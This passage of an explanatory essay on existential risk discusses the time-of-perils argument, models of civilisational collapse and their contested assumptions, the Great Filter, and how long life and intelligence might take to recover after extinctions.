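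Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, concludes from this kind of model that high estimates of risk tend to weaken the case for reducing it, since a humanity that faces great danger in every century won't last long anyway.

If existential risk is 1 in 6 in every century, humanity can expect to survive five more centuries on average. Removing all the risk from this century raises that average to six. If the risk is 1 in 100 in every century, the same action raises the average from 99 centuries to 100, which is also a gain of one century.

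The answer is very different if the danger is temporary. If the risk is 1 in 6 this century but 1 in 10,000 in every later one, removing this century's risk adds nearly 1,700 centuries to humanity's future on average. Ord expects something like this because he thinks humanity will either bring the risk down within a few centuries or fail. The case for treating this century as uniquely important therefore depends on a forecast that people will later become much safer, which the growth of human power does not support.

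### Models of civilisations and their planets

Some researchers have used equations to study whether technological civilisations tend to ruin their planets. In 2018, the astrophysicist Adam Frank and colleagues modelled a population that grows by using energy. This energy use changes the planet's environment, which raises the death rate. In the model, the civilisation can switch to a cleaner source of energy.

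The model produced a few typical outcomes. In some runs, the population levelled off gently. In others, it overshot, lost many members and then stabilised. In the worst runs, it collapsed completely, sometimes even after switching to clean energy, because the planet had already begun to change by itself.

These results show that a civilisation can switch to clean energy too late to prevent its collapse. We can't tell from them how often that happens, because nobody has observed another civilisation and the researchers had to choose the strength of each effect. In a model where pollution kills people and the planet recovers slowly, those choices determine whether the civilisation collapses or survives.

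In 2020, Mauro Bologna and Gerardo Aquino applied a simpler model to the Earth. N is the number of people and R is the area of forest:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/βR)

dR/dt = r′R(1 − R/K) − aNR

The first equation gives population growth. The population can't stay above βR, a limit proportional to the area of forest. The second equation gives the change in forest area. Forest regrows towards its natural maximum, K, and people clear it at a rate that depends on how many people there are and how much forest is left. The other letters are constants. Bologna and Aquino concluded that humanity has less than a 10% chance of avoiding a catastrophic collapse, which could come within decades.

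News outlets still report this kind of result as a forecast. IBTimes UK's *Scientists Issue Grim Warning Over End of Civilisation* (2026) describes a study that matches theirs. But the result follows largely from three assumptions:

- **People can't live without forest.** In the model, halving the forest halves the number of people the Earth can support. In reality, people have cleared about a third of the world's forest while their numbers rose about 2,000-fold.
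- **Clearing is fast.** They used a loss of about 200,000 km² a year, at which the forests would last 100 to 200 years. That figure leaves out regrowth and planting. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization put the net loss in the 2010s at about 47,000 km² a year, at which they would last more than 800.
- **Escape requires extraordinary technology.** A civilisation counts as safe only if, before it collapses, it can build a Dyson sphere, a structure that captures most of the energy of its star. People could avoid running out of forest by far simpler means, such as growing more food on existing fields.

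Both papers also use Easter Island as an example of a society that destroyed its own resources. In 2024, Víctor Moreno-Mayar and colleagues studied the genomes of past islanders and found no sign of a population collapse before Europeans arrived.

### The Great Filter

The economist Robin Hanson proposed the Great Filter in the 1990s to explain why astronomers see no sign of other civilisations. The Galaxy has billions of planets, and a civilisation that spread between stars could have filled it long ago. Since none seems to have done so, at least one step between lifeless matter and a spreading civilisation must be extremely unlikely.

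The unlikely step could lie in humanity's past, if life almost never begins or almost never gets beyond simple cells. It could also lie ahead, if nearly all technological civilisations destroy themselves. If 1,000 civilisations as advanced as ours have arisen in the Galaxy and none has spread, the chance that such a civilisation will spread is probably well below 1%. But if ours is the first, the absence of others is no evidence about our chances.

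This is why Bostrom wrote in 2008 that he hoped space probes would find no life on Mars. If life had begun independently on two neighbouring planets, the origin of life would not be the unlikely step, and the filter would be more likely to lie ahead of us.

Environmental collapse would make a poor filter. To explain why we see no other civilisations, it would have to stop almost all of them permanently, including those with different biology, politics and planets. A civilisation that recovered 10,000 years after collapsing would have another chance to become detectable, and that delay is very short compared with the age of the Galaxy.

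The absence of visible alien civilisations may also not be a puzzle. Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Ord showed in 2018 that estimates of how often life and intelligence arise are uncertain by so many orders of magnitude that there is a substantial chance we are alone in the observable universe. This absence is therefore only slight evidence that civilisations destroy themselves, and hardly any evidence about how they would do so.

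### What would be lost

Recovery from a mass extinction takes far longer than people have existed. James Kirchner and Anne Weil found in 2000 that new groups of animals appeared fastest about 10 million years after each peak in extinctions, which is 50 times the age of our species. Matt Davis and colleagues estimated in 2018 that mammals would need 3 to 5 million years of evolution to make up for the losses expected over the next 50 years.

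Some parts of the living world would recover sooner. *How Life Recovered From Earth's Worst One-day Disaster* (Cowing, 2026) describes thousands of burrows, nests and bite marks in Colorado left by animals that lived there after the end-Cretaceous impact. At the same site, Tyler Lyson and colleagues found in 2019 that the number of mammal species had roughly doubled within 100,000 years. But abundant animal life is not a full recovery, and extinct species never return.

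Earth will remain habitable long enough for life to recover from many mass extinctions. The Sun brightens by about 1% every 100 million years, which will eventually make the planet too hot for complex life or leave too little carbon dioxide in the air for plants. Published estimates of when plants will die out range from about 0.9 to 1.9 billion years from now. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins say animals have several billion years left, which is hard to reconcile with those estimates because animals need plants for food. Even 0.9 billion years is almost 14 times as long as the period since the dinosaurs died out.

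No one knows whether another technological species would evolve in that time. Large brains and simple tool use have evolved separately in apes and crows, so parts of human intelligence are not unique. But in more than 500 million years of animal life, only one species is known to have developed industry. Australia and South America were isolated for tens of millions of years, and nothing similar evolved on either.

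The physicist Brandon Carter argued in 1983 that intelligence probably takes much longer to evolve than most planets allow, and that humans were lucky. He reasoned that if intelligence usually evolved quickly, it should have appeared earlier, but humans appeared after most of Earth's habitable time had passed. Daniel Mills and colleagues, including Frank, disputed this in 2025. They think complex life had to wait for the right conditions, such as enough oxygen, and then evolved about as soon as it could. Those conditions already exist, so on their view a second technological species would be much more likely than on Carter's.

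The odds would also depend on what survived. If a disease killed only humans, other apes and monkeys would remain, and a successor might evolve in only millions or tens of millions of years. The odds would be far worse if only microbes survived, because microbes took nearly 3 billion years to give rise to the first animals, and the Earth will probably not stay habitable long enough for that to happen again.
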